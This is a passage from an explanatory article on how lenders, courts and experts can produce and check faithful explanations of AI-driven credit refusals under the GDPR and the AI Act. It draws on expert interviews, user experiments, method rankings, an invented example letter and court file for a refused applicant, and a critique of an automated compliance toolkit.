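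An expert can test the claim about causes by intervening, most simply by changing the letter and rerunning the model. If the lender's account also refers to a part inside the network, the expert can alter that part and compare the effect with the effect of altering a random part of the same size. Applying the whole method to a network with random weights would show whether it produces explanations even when there is nothing to explain. Any mapping or label should also work for names and phrases that were not used to create it.

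Another team should then repeat the analysis without seeing the original account. To do this systematically, Mahale proposes that the experts list every setting they consider defensible, run the analysis with all combinations, and report the share of combinations that lead to the most common statement. A judge then does not have to decide which setting is correct. Mahale's most lenient threshold for accepting a statement is 80%, and the GPT-2 statements reached 41%. Even complete agreement could come from a flaw in a shared method, so the other team should preferably use a different one.

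Finally, the expert should state how much the account leaves unexplained. In the prediction test, the account wrongly predicted the outcome of 30 of 200 applications, or 15%. The court also needs to know which 30. If most of them came with letters in imperfect German, the account is a poor guide to this applicant's refusal, however accurate it is overall. An account of the network's internal steps needs a separate figure for the activity it leaves out. That figure can be good even when the account misses a lot. The autoencoders, for example, reproduced 71% of the variation but missed most of the features. The CJEU set no minimum for any of these checks, so the national court would have to decide how large an unexplained share it can accept.

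## What lawyers and lay readers make of explanations

The GDPR requires an explanation to match the model and to be understandable to a refused applicant. A court's expert can confirm the match, but not that the applicant will understand the explanation. Researchers have therefore shown explanations to lawyers and ordinary readers and recorded how they interpreted them.

### Nine lawyers and a refused loan

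In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to judge explanations of a refused bank loan. They approached about thirty academics and practitioners who specialize in the GDPR and automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire, answering as the bank's in-house legal adviser, and six gave interviews of about half an hour.

The loan model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It was trained on German credit records and classified 81.5% of test cases correctly. Every expert judged global SHAP and two of the other three explanations in the table, once for a customer the model had correctly rated as high-risk and once for a customer it had rated wrongly.

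| Explanation | What the experts saw | Experts | Main complaint | Enough to contest the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | A chart of the inputs that matter most on average | 9 | Nothing about this customer | No |
| Local SHAP | Two charts dividing this customer's result among the inputs | 8 | Confusing charts | Evenly split |
| DiCE | A table with two counterfactuals | 6 | Unclear how the program chose them | Yes, by a small majority |
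| LORE | A rule behind the refusal and a rule for approval | 4 | Unclear what happens if something else changes | No, or undecided |

The experts mostly thought that global SHAP, local SHAP and DiCE would not let a customer check whether the decision was lawful and fair. They disagreed about LORE. One expert called the local SHAP charts "too difficult for me". Another suspected that the global SHAP chart was misleading, because it seemed to suggest that moving money from savings to a checking account would improve a customer's chances.

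The experts wanted to know how much each of the customer's own figures had counted and at what value a figure would have changed the decision. One also asked about the training data and the final risk score. In two interviews, experts wanted the bank to justify the decision as well as explain how the model reached it.

No single method satisfied the experts. They generally favored combining an explanation of the system with one about the customer, and adding plain text to any chart. One suggested layered explanations that let readers click for more detail. State and colleagues conclude that compliance with the GDPR depends on how well an explanation lets people exercise their rights, and they don't declare any of the four compliant. A month after the study appeared, the CJEU confirmed the experts' most basic objection when it ruled that a controller must explain the individual result as well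 as the system.

One expert thought the DiCE table would make a customer happy because it showed how to improve an application, but could not see how it would help anyone assess discrimination. Huang and Grote describe this difference between advice and objection.

The experts gave much the same answers about the correct refusal and the mistaken one. One said they would need the same information either way. This is legally sound, because the right to an explanation does not depend on whether the decision was right. But a court could not tell from the experts' ratings which customer the bank had wrongly refused.

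Nine experts can find problems with an explanation but cannot show how common those problems are, and they can miss others. No one raised a conflict between the bank's interests and the customer's in the questionnaires, yet one interviewee saw "conflicts in many dimensions". No customers took part, so the experts had to guess what an average customer would understand.

Lawyers in other studies had similar difficulties. Górski describes research in which lawyers received passages where an AI system had marked the fragments most relevant to its classification. In tax law, lawyers found the technical explanations completely unlike their usual material.

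An earlier project started from legal needs instead of existing methods. According to State and colleagues, Huynh and colleagues worked with regulators in 2021 to identify 13 categories of explanation for a loan decision, each with a legal rationale. Their demonstration program covers eight of these categories in ordinary language, including how the lender collected the data, and draws on an audit trail of what the system did.

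### Eight specialists on the AI Act

*From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) reports interviews about the AI Act with a more varied group. Of the 50 people contacted, eight were interviewed, including consultants, a data engineer, two researchers in language technology and one legal expert. The interviews centered on Articles 13 and 14, which concern the people who use or oversee a system, such as bank employees, more than the people it affects.

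The interviewees broadly agreed that an explanation must suit its reader. One said that tools such as SHAP are too technical for most users. They complained that the AI Act does not specify what counts as transparent or interpretable. Some feared that companies would respond with superficial explanations that are easy to produce but help nobody. They asked for clearer standards, rules for particular industries, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test a method under supervision.

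Two interviewees also said that greater transparency reduces accuracy, but interviews can't establish whether it does. The fear of empty explanations is better supported, since the bank that Berlin's authority fined in 2023 had answered its customer with general remarks about scoring.

### A ranking of methods for the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to supply some of the missing guidance by scoring ten explanation methods that work with any model. They did the scoring without consulting any readers.

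The researchers began by scoring each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties. Three concern faithfulness: whether the explanation names only inputs that mattered, whether it misses any, and whether it covers the model's whole rationale. Two concern robustness: whether similar cases get similar explanations, and how easily someone could manipulate the result. The last two are brevity and level of detail. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers reviewed them against the literature and changed every one. The scores only compare these ten methods with each other.

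A legal expert on the team then worked out which properties each provision requires. Mandatory properties have a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. For Article 86, the formula amounts to:

Score = (faithfulness + robustness + brevity) / 3

Each part of the score is a weighted average of the marks, divided by 5. Anchors, the short rules described earlier, have two relevant marks for faithfulness, 4 and 3, which give 0.70. For robustness, they have a 1 at full weight and a 3 at half weight. The weighted average is (1 + 1.5)/1.5 = 1.67, and dividing by 5 gives 0.33. Their 5 for brevity gives 1.00. Their overall score is the average of the three parts, (0.70 + 0.33 + 1.00)/3 = 0.68.

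| Provision of the AI Act | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86, explanations for affected people | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14, instructions and human oversight | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | PDP, 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | PDP, 0.70 |

RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build a list of rules. PDP draws a curve of the model's average output as one input changes.

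The lower places depend heavily on single marks. By the same arithmetic, two other methods, DiCE and CEM, tie with RuleSHAP under Article 86. If anchors had received a 4 for brevity instead of a 5, they would have dropped from second place to fifth. The order held when Sovrano and colleagues changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the marks, and a different judgment there could easily change the order.

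SHAP's lead is larger, but it depends on two top marks for faithfulness that assume an exact calculation. Estimates can be less faithful, according to the paper, and a lender would have to estimate the shares for an input as long as a letter. If both marks fell to 3, SHAP would score just below anchors. The seven properties also don't cover the choice of comparison group, which was enough to change the main reason for the refusal in the one-unit loan example.

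Sovrano and colleagues say that the scores do not prove compliance. They also deliberately left out presentation, which helps explain why they rank first a method that State's experts found confusing. For Article 86, they suggest starting with SHAP and adding counterfactuals or simple rules for readers who need a less complex explanation. The applicant might then see only the simple rule, and somebody would have to check that rule against the model too.

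Legal requirements also give reason to doubt that one explanation method can be best in every case. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives requirements for explanation methods from European law. According to Dhaini and colleagues, it found that different laws require different properties and that current methods often fall short, particularly on faithfulness and on estimating their own confidence. In 2026, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber published a systematic review of the field. SmarterArticles reports that they found the literature meant to connect law and explainable AI mostly fails to do so.

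### Experiments with lay readers

Developers often release explanation methods without testing them on people. State and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which only 21% of counterfactual methods had been tested in an experiment with people. However, *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 107 experiments that tested explanations on people.

Experimenters measure understanding by asking people how well they understand, or by testing them, for example by asking them to predict what the model will do next. The two methods can give different results. A loan applicant who is told that an income of 40 would have been enough may feel that they completely understand the decision. They may still wrongly predict that a job at that salary in another city would get them the loan, because nobody told them that their years at the address also count.

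The table summarizes some of the results that Reinhard and colleagues report. They compare the experiments qualitatively and do not calculate an average effect.

| Kind of explanation | Favorable results | Unfavorable results |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs or reasons behind the output | Readers felt better informed and trusted the system more | No significant effect in some experiments, and less sense of control in one |
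| Counterfactual | Less over-reliance on AI among experts and laypeople | More mental effort than examples |
| Similar cases | Worked better than a list of inputs in one experiment | Lower perceived fairness when shown next to other kinds |
| The model's confidence in its output | Can help people judge when to trust it | No better understanding of the system |
| How the whole model works | None in this comparison | The most mental effort, and sometimes worse decisions |

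The review cites a 2021 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which showing people a model's inner workings did not make them better at identifying its errors, possibly because it exposed them to more complexity. This fits the CJEU's view that a formula alone is not an explanation.

Experimenters usually measure error detection by counting how many wrong recommendations people reject. They also need to count how many correct ones people reject. If 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, someone who rejects all 100 catches every error but also rejects 80 correct recommendations. The task also differs from an applicant's, because participants can overrule the AI's advice, as a bank employee might, whereas an applicant receives a finished decision and has no others to compare it with.

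Ratings of fairness are harder to interpret. Advocate General Richard de la Tour suggested showing people anonymized examples of similar cases, and in some experiments such examples made decisions seem less fair. That may be a point in their favor, because an applicant who learns that the bank approved somebody with a nearly identical record has good reason to think the refusal unfair. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2024) identified seven typical claims about how explanations promote fairness in 175 articles, and gave important caveats for them.

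### Trust in a false explanation

An explanation can also make people more willing to accept a decision against them. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports research from University College Dublin on rulings that judges make with the help of AI. Explaining how the AI reaches decisions significantly increased people's trust in these rulings and reduced their intention to appeal when they lost. This prevents pointless appeals when the ruling is sound, but it also discourages people from contesting wrong rulings, which is the opposite of what the CJEU wants explanations to do.

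Readers' trust cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, because readers respond only to the text. Suppose the lender tells two applicants that it refused them because of a missed payment. This is true for the first applicant, but the second applicant's surname caused the model's refusal. The letters are identical, so readers will find them equally clear and convincing. State's experts could not have noticed this difference either, because the study assumed that the bank's explanations were truthful.

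Many of the experiments could not have tested faithfulness, because they involved no AI computation for an explanation to match. According to Reinhard and colleagues, only a few used a working AI system. Many relied on written scenarios, mock-ups or a person secretly playing the part of the AI, which let the researchers control how accurate it appeared.

A test of understanding can come closer to checking an explanation's accuracy if researchers compare readers' predictions with the real model's decisions on the same cases, because a misleading explanation will then lower readers' scores. If researchers instead take the correct answers from the explanation, they learn only whether people read it properly. As in the expert's prediction test, a good result would support the explanation only as a way to forecast the model's decisions.

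Researchers could measure the danger that people will trust a decision whether or not its explanation is true. They would give one group a true explanation and another group an equally fluent false one, then compare how much each group trusts the decision.

A lender should therefore check an explanation against the model before testing it with readers, and check it again after every rewrite. Suppose readers struggle with "compared with our average applicant, your income lowered your score most", and the lender shortens it to "your income was too low". More people will understand the new sentence, but it is inaccurate for the first applicant, who would have got the loan on the same income after six years at the address.

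## A draft description of one decision and the arguments over it

The two drafts below show how a lender might write down an explanation it has checked against the model. They concern the first applicant, whose application the lender refused after rating it with Kimi K3. One draft is a letter to the applicant, and the other is a file for an authority or a court. All facts about the lender, the applicant and the model's behavior, including the test results, are invented.

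### The letter to the applicant

Loredan's *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design* offers a template for explaining an automated decision afterwards. The template covers the system's purpose, a simple overview of its logic, the decision, the data that contributed most, a contrasting outcome, the person's rights and a contact. In Loredan's example, a shop tells a customer that its system "picked up on" their visits to the fitness section. The template has no section for explaining how the shop knows the system did this, so the letter here adds the lender's tests.

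> *All facts in this illustration are invented.* On 24 November 2026 we refused your application for a loan. A computer program made this decision, and no employee took part. The program uses a language model, Kimi K3, to rate from 0 to 100 how likely an applicant is to repay. We approve ratings of 60 or more, and yours was 54. The model received your income (€30,000), your payment record (one missed payment), your time at your address (two years) and your letter, including your name. The model does not always give the same rating, so we ran your application another 20 times. It passed 6 times. Without the sentence about your stay in hospital, it passed 15 times out of 20. With an income of €40,000 and nothing else changed, it passed 17 times. We do not know everything that affected your rating. You can ask an employee to decide again, correct your data, send us new information or dispute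 the decision. You can also choose up to five other changes for us to test. For any of these, you can write to Jana Weber at the address below. You may also complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

The statement about income would have been a true answer by itself, and a lender worried about complaints would much prefer to send only that. The lender should therefore choose its tests before it refuses anybody. For instance, it could remove each sentence of the applicant's letter in turn, change the surname, correct the German and vary each figure, then report every change that moves the approval rate by more than 20 percentage points.

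Six approvals in 20 runs are compatible with a true approval rate of about 15% to 52%, and 15 approvals with a rate of about 53% to 89%. These ranges do not quite overlap, so the finding about the hospital is fairly safe. But 20 runs are too few to show that the surname made no difference.

| What the letter tells the applicant | Source | Condition it serves | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
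| The rating and the pass mark | Record of the decision | True to the procedure | Another rule rejected the application before the rating mattered |
| The data the model received | The exact text sent to the model | Clear about the data | The lender's software added something, such as a credit report |
| What would have changed the result | New runs on a saved copy of the model | Sufficient to contest | The copy or the instruction differs from the one used that day |
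| How to contest | The lender's complaints procedure | Sufficient to contest | The employee simply confirms the model's rating |
| The letter as a whole | Tests with readers | Short and intelligible | Readers feel informed but misjudge what would get them the loan |

### The file for an authority or a court

The file depends mostly on what the lender recorded on the day of the refusal. Piernot and Ana Jankov warn in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the instruction, the thresholds or any later processing. Suppliers also update the models they host, so a company may be unable to establish which configuration produced a disputed result.

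This lender downloaded Kimi K3, so it can keep the weights. It can also record a hash, a short code computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them.

| Item in the file | Source | Condition it serves | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card and error rates by group | Moonshot and the lender | Sufficient to contest the system's use | They describe another version, or applicants unlike this one |
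| Instruction, form, letter and settings | The lender's log | Clear about the data | The log leaves out text that other software added |
| Hash of the weights and of the program that runs them | The lender's server | True to the procedure | The lender computed it after an update |
| Repeated runs | The court's expert | True to the procedure, sufficient to contest | An edit changed more than the expert intended |
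| Finding about the model's internals | The court's expert | True to the procedure | The label does not fit what the expert measured |
| Repetition of that finding | A second team | True to the procedure | Both teams share a flawed method |
| What remains unexplained | Both teams | True to the procedure | The test cases were easier than this one |

If the model wrote out any reasoning before giving the rating, the file should keep that text but not present it as the cause of the refusal. Syed and colleagues similarly expect compliance for multi-step AI agents to depend more on reconstructing inputs, uses of other software, approvals and outcomes than on displaying the agent's reasoning.

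For the court, the expert runs each version of the application 200 times.

| Version of the application (invented results) | Approvals in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61 |
| Without the sentence about the hospital | 148 |
| Hospital stay replaced by an employer who paid late | 143 |
| Letter in flawless German | 74 |
| Different surname | 64 |
| Income of €40,000 | 171 |
| Unchanged, with a direction for illness neutralized inside the model | 118 |
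| Unchanged, with a random direction neutralized (average of 20 tries) | 63 |

The version that blames a late salary is a control. It still excuses the missed payment but doesn't mention illness, and approvals rise almost as much as when the whole sentence is deleted. This suggests that mentioning the illness lowered the rating and that the excuse hardly helped. The control is imperfect because a late salary could affect the rating in some other way.

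The surname result leaves open whether names matter, because the true difference could be anything from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 11. For the German, the range is from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 16. The expert should report both as unresolved and run each version about 2,000 times, which would narrow the margin to roughly 3 points either way.

The expert found the direction for illness by comparing activations for 400 other letters, then tested it on 100 new ones. It correctly flagged 44 of the 50 that mentioned an illness and wrongly flagged 2 of the 50 that didn't. A second team repeated the analysis with 36 combinations of layers, letters and measures that both teams had agreed were defensible. In 31 of them (86%), neutralizing the direction raised approvals by at least half as much as the expert had found.

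Whether 86% is enough depends on how much disagreement the court will tolerate. Mahale considers thresholds of 80%, 90% and 95%, and the invented finding would meet only the 80% minimum.

The last part of the file covers what remains unexplained. Nobody knows how the model combined the income, the payment record and the address. The expert also attaches every test decision that the account of the model predicted wrongly.

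Most refusals would never need such a file, because few disputes would justify paying two teams to examine a network the size of Kimi K3. Any refused applicant could still get the letter, since the few hundred runs it requires cost little.

### Causes and justification

Engelfriet (2025), in *An Uninterpretable Right*, argues that a right to an explanation reassures people but misleads them. Legal explanations presuppose that somebody can understand what caused a decision and justify it. Engelfriet thinks most modern machine learning systems cannot meaningfully supply an understandable cause or a justification. Counterfactuals do not solve this, because they describe a statistical result without showing that it is legitimate. *An Uninterpretable Right* accepts that explanations can help auditors, and proposes a four-part "legitimacy bridge" to tie transparency to justification.

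This is too pessimistic about causes. The runs in the file identify one cause of the refusal and measure how much it mattered, and nobody has to understand the whole network to do that. But Engelfriet is right about justification, because no number of runs can show whether a lender ought to hold an illness against somebody. The law already answers that question, so the model does not have to. The danger arises when a lender presents a list of causes as if it showed that the refusal was justified.

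Górski calls technical explanations on their own a "regulatory fiction", because a company can comply on paper while the consumer gains nothing to act on. He compares a bank that uses a score to a judge who consults an expert witness. The judge may nearly always follow the expert, but cannot justify a ruling just by citing the expert's conclusion. Similarly, the bank has to argue from the facts and the applicable provisions rather than just point to the score.

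The provisions that apply to this refusal include the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and proportionate information about a consumer's finances, excluding health data. The lender could argue that a missed payment and a modest income made repayment too doubtful, and a court that saw only the application form might agree. Judging by the runs, however, the application would probably have passed if the letter had not mentioned the hospital. Whether the lender broke the rule on health data depends on what influenced the rating. When the rules forbid a particular influence, justifying a decision under them therefore requires a causal account.

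Górski also suggests that language models could write the justifications from case data and the output of explanation tools, supported by a layer of logical rules. He acknowledges that such models can present false information as fact. A more specific risk is that the model would write a flawless argument about the missed payment, whether or not it affected the decision, because that is the reason a lender is supposed to have.

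Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, avoid this problem by defining a justification as a description of the norms and values that guide a system's use. Their definition excludes generated text that merely rationalizes one of the model's decisions. They want justifications to present several points of view and invite objections. In their account, the institution states its norms and then supplies a record that shows whether it followed them. Others can hold the institution responsible if the record does not match the norms.

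The lender's letter has the record but lacks the norms. It needs another paragraph:

> *Illustration.* We consider missed payments because past customers who had missed one were more likely to miss others. We are not allowed to count illness against you. Our tests suggest that the model did, so an employee will now decide your application without the model.

The lender needed the runs to write the last sentence, but the applicant would not have learned from them that the lender had done anything wrong.

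### What the law asks of human decision-makers

A loan officer could not list everything that influenced a refusal either. Kolářová and Schmude cite Vredenburgh's argument that people rarely care about the exact mental process behind a human decision and want to know whether somebody can defend the decision. Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025) write in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that the European Convention on Human Rights requires judges to give reasons for their verdicts and disclose the relevant documents to the parties. Neither duty covers a judge's mood or intuitions, although these may well have affected the outcome.

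But what influenced a person's decision does sometimes matter in law. The American rule that lenders may state only reasons they actually considered also applies when an employee refuses the loan. And a European lender that has to rebut a presumption of discrimination usually does so by showing that something else explains the decision.

The law thus holds human decision-makers to a limited causal standard. The reasons they give must be real, and certain influences must be absent, but they need not account for everything else. Applied to a model, this standard would rule out a plausible but untested explanation, but it would not require a complete trace of the network. The CJEU's words about the procedure "actually applied" may require more, since they cover how the model works as well as its forbidden influences.

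There are good reasons to expect more of a model than of a loan officer. A model can be made to decide again 200 times without the information about the hospital, which is impossible with an officer. A model also decides far more cases. Metikoš and Van Domselaar point out that errors in AI used by courts would affect many people at once, unlike the errors of a single judge.

Metikoš and Van Domselaar also describe a law-and-economics view, on which a right to an explanation is worth having only if the errors it prevents would cost more than the explanations do. Minor disputes may not deserve an explanation on this view, and the one over CK's phone contract, at 10 euros a month, might have been among them. An unfaithful explanation is worth even less, because it can lead people to contest factors that barely affected the decision. Rights-based theories reject this calculation, and the GDPR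 is closer to them, since it sets no minimum sum for the right to apply. Metikoš and Van Domselaar lean toward a relational theory, which they think could best protect people's ability to contest decisions in practice.

### Preparing for a dispute before the first refusal

Metikoš's dissertation, *Enabling contestation* (2026), starts from the same difficulty as Engelfriet but still supports the right to an explanation. It compares the rules for AI used by courts in the EU, Brazil and China, and acknowledges that some opaque models are technically difficult to explain faithfully. In an interview, D-ITP's *ai in court* (2026), Metikoš adds that it can even be impossible. The dissertation concludes that courts should take technical and organizational measures while a system is still in development. The right to an explanation then becomes a requirement for the system, as well as something a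 person can claim afterwards.

Loredan finds a similar duty already in Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires controllers to build data protection into their systems, both when they choose how to process data and while they process it. Loredan argues that a lender that picks a model it cannot explain cannot later plead technical impossibility, because it made that choice itself. Loredan puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 25 at €20 million or 4% of turnover, but Article 83 sets it at €10 million or 2%. The higher limit applies to breaches of the right to information.

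Article 25 also lets controllers take cost, risk and the state of the art into account, so a lender could argue that good explanations are still too expensive. Loredan acknowledges the costs and raises the problem of products already in use that nobody designed to be explainable. Loredan also asks whether authorities and courts could handle a large increase in requests.

The saved weights, complete log and list of tests for the draft file must all exist before the lender refuses anybody. A lender that rents its model also needs a contract that requires the supplier to keep old versions and disclose changes. Metikoš and Van Domselaar recommend that courts negotiate such safeguards before working with outside developers, and note that developers may refuse or charge more.

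Good preparation does not fully answer Engelfriet's objection. Even with perfect records, the expert may be able to reproduce the refusal and still find no principle behind it short enough to state. Loredan and Metikoš are more convincing about the many failures with a simpler cause, such as a supplier deleting the version that made the decision.

### How a sound finding can mislead a court

Suppose both teams did their work well and the finding about illness is correct. A court could still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

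The expert named the direction "illness" after the letters used to find it. The measurements show only that the direction correctly separated 92 of 100 new letters by whether they mentioned an illness. It missed 6 of the 50 that did. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar pitfall for internal features, which may fail to respond to some cases of the concept they supposedly represent. The direction might also respond to any interruption of work, and illness may have been the most common kind in the sample. The name may lead a judge to conclude, without enough evidence, that the model has a concept of illness and counts it against people. The file should therefore describe the direction by what it did in the tests and attach the letters on which it failed.

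A diagram would be even easier to misread, because an arrow from "hospital" to "lower rating" looks like a complete explanation. Removing the sentence added 87 approvals, but neutralizing the direction added only 57, so about a third of the sentence's effect must have come through something other than the direction. The arrow also omits income, although a higher income raised approvals more than any other change the expert tested.

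The refusal came from one particular set of weights, and the expert's report describes that model only if the hash in the report matches the hash in the decision log. Because Kimi K3 is expensive to run, an expert may study a smaller model instead, or reuse a finding from last year's version. Even when the expert studies the right model, Lan and colleagues warn that steering may work less well on inputs unlike those used to develop it.

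Reports rarely include failed analyses. In Mahale's experiment on GPT-2 small, more than half of the combinations of settings produced no circuit that met the required threshold. The failure rate was 0.3% when success was measured by how much the model's output suffers without the circuit, but 78% when it was measured by how well the circuit works alone. An expert who used only the first measure could truthfully report that nearly every search had succeeded. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that single, unstable estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety or its internal mechanisms. The file should therefore list every analysis the teams planned in advance, including those that found nothing.

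Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other about a mechanism. A third study later showed that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose tracing each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, so that a reader can see which claims fail if an experiment or assumption turns out to be wrong. They also caution that passing a checklist can give a study a false sense of rigor.

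Finally, an applicant who receives 80 pages about layers and directions may decide that only a specialist could object, so even an accurate description could protect the lender from a complaint. The letter therefore leaves out the internal finding and offers five tests of the applicant's choice. The first page of the file could also help the judge by stating in ordinary language which result would refute the finding. Here, the finding would be wrong if removing the sentence about the hospital did not increase approvals.

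### Software that writes the file

Software can already draft part of such a file. Glassbox is a free toolkit that, according to its project page, generates all nine sections of the AI Act's Annex IV documentation from a single command. If a model's weights are available, Glassbox looks for the smallest group of attention heads (components that move information between words) that accounts for one prediction. If a company can only rent the model, Glassbox varies the input and observes the output. Mahale developed it as an MSc project, and the page says it is not a commercial product.

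One sample report on the page, about an automated credit scoring system, has the status "COMPLIANT", and the page calls reports of this kind "suitable for regulatory submission". Another sample says that a circuit with a score of 0.73 "Meets Article 15(1) accuracy threshold", but Article 15(1) requires an appropriate level of accuracy and sets no such threshold. The score also measures how well the circuit accounts for the model's output, not whether that output is accurate, so the circuit could score well even if the model were wrong about every borrower.

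The evidence comes from small, old models. The main test is the name-completion task from Mahale's experiment. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small completes about 80% of the sentences correctly. The software grades its explanations from A to D. Its explanation of GPT-2 small gets a C, and its explanations of the larger GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large each get a D.

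Even these grades depend on an approximation. The score is the harmonic mean of two measures: how much of the prediction the circuit recovers on its own, and how much the prediction worsens without it. For the same circuit in GPT-2 Medium, a quick approximation puts the first measure at 35%, while the exact calculation gives about 61%. With the exact figure, the page's own formula gives a score of 0.34 instead of 0.28, which raises the grade from D to C.

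In the test closest to lending, a model has to continue the text "The loan applicant has a credit score of 620. The bank decision is". The software treats "approved" as the correct answer, though nothing in the text makes it correct. GPT-2 small gets a B on this test. The largest models the page lists as tested have about 1.5 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has almost 1,900 times as many.

Another function traces bias through a chain of AI programs by counting the bias-related words that each program's text shares with the next program's text. It then names the "most liable agent". Shared words may justify examining a program more closely, but they cannot establish who is liable.

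The legal notices on the same page disclose most of this. They state that the grades rest on a single test prompt, that no EU body has endorsed the thresholds, and that people at the company must review everything before using it with regulators. But an official who receives a finished report marked "COMPLIANT" may never see the project page. The page also still lists August 2026 as the start of enforcement, though the EU has since postponed that date for credit scoring systems.

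The best evidence against treating such reports as proof comes from the developer, Mahale, who in August 2026 published the study of GPT-2 small in which defensible analyses usually led to different Annex IV statements. The study used another team's software, so it did not test Glassbox directly, but the model and task were the same. Using the same measure of success in every analysis reduced disagreement more than any other single fix. Even then, the statements differed in 59.4% of pairs.

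The toolkit's audit log would be more useful to the lender than its grades. Each entry carries a hash that links it to the rest of the log, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. This would let a court confirm that nobody had changed the record of the refusal after the applicant complained. But the chain would still be intact if the lender had never logged the instruction it gave the model.
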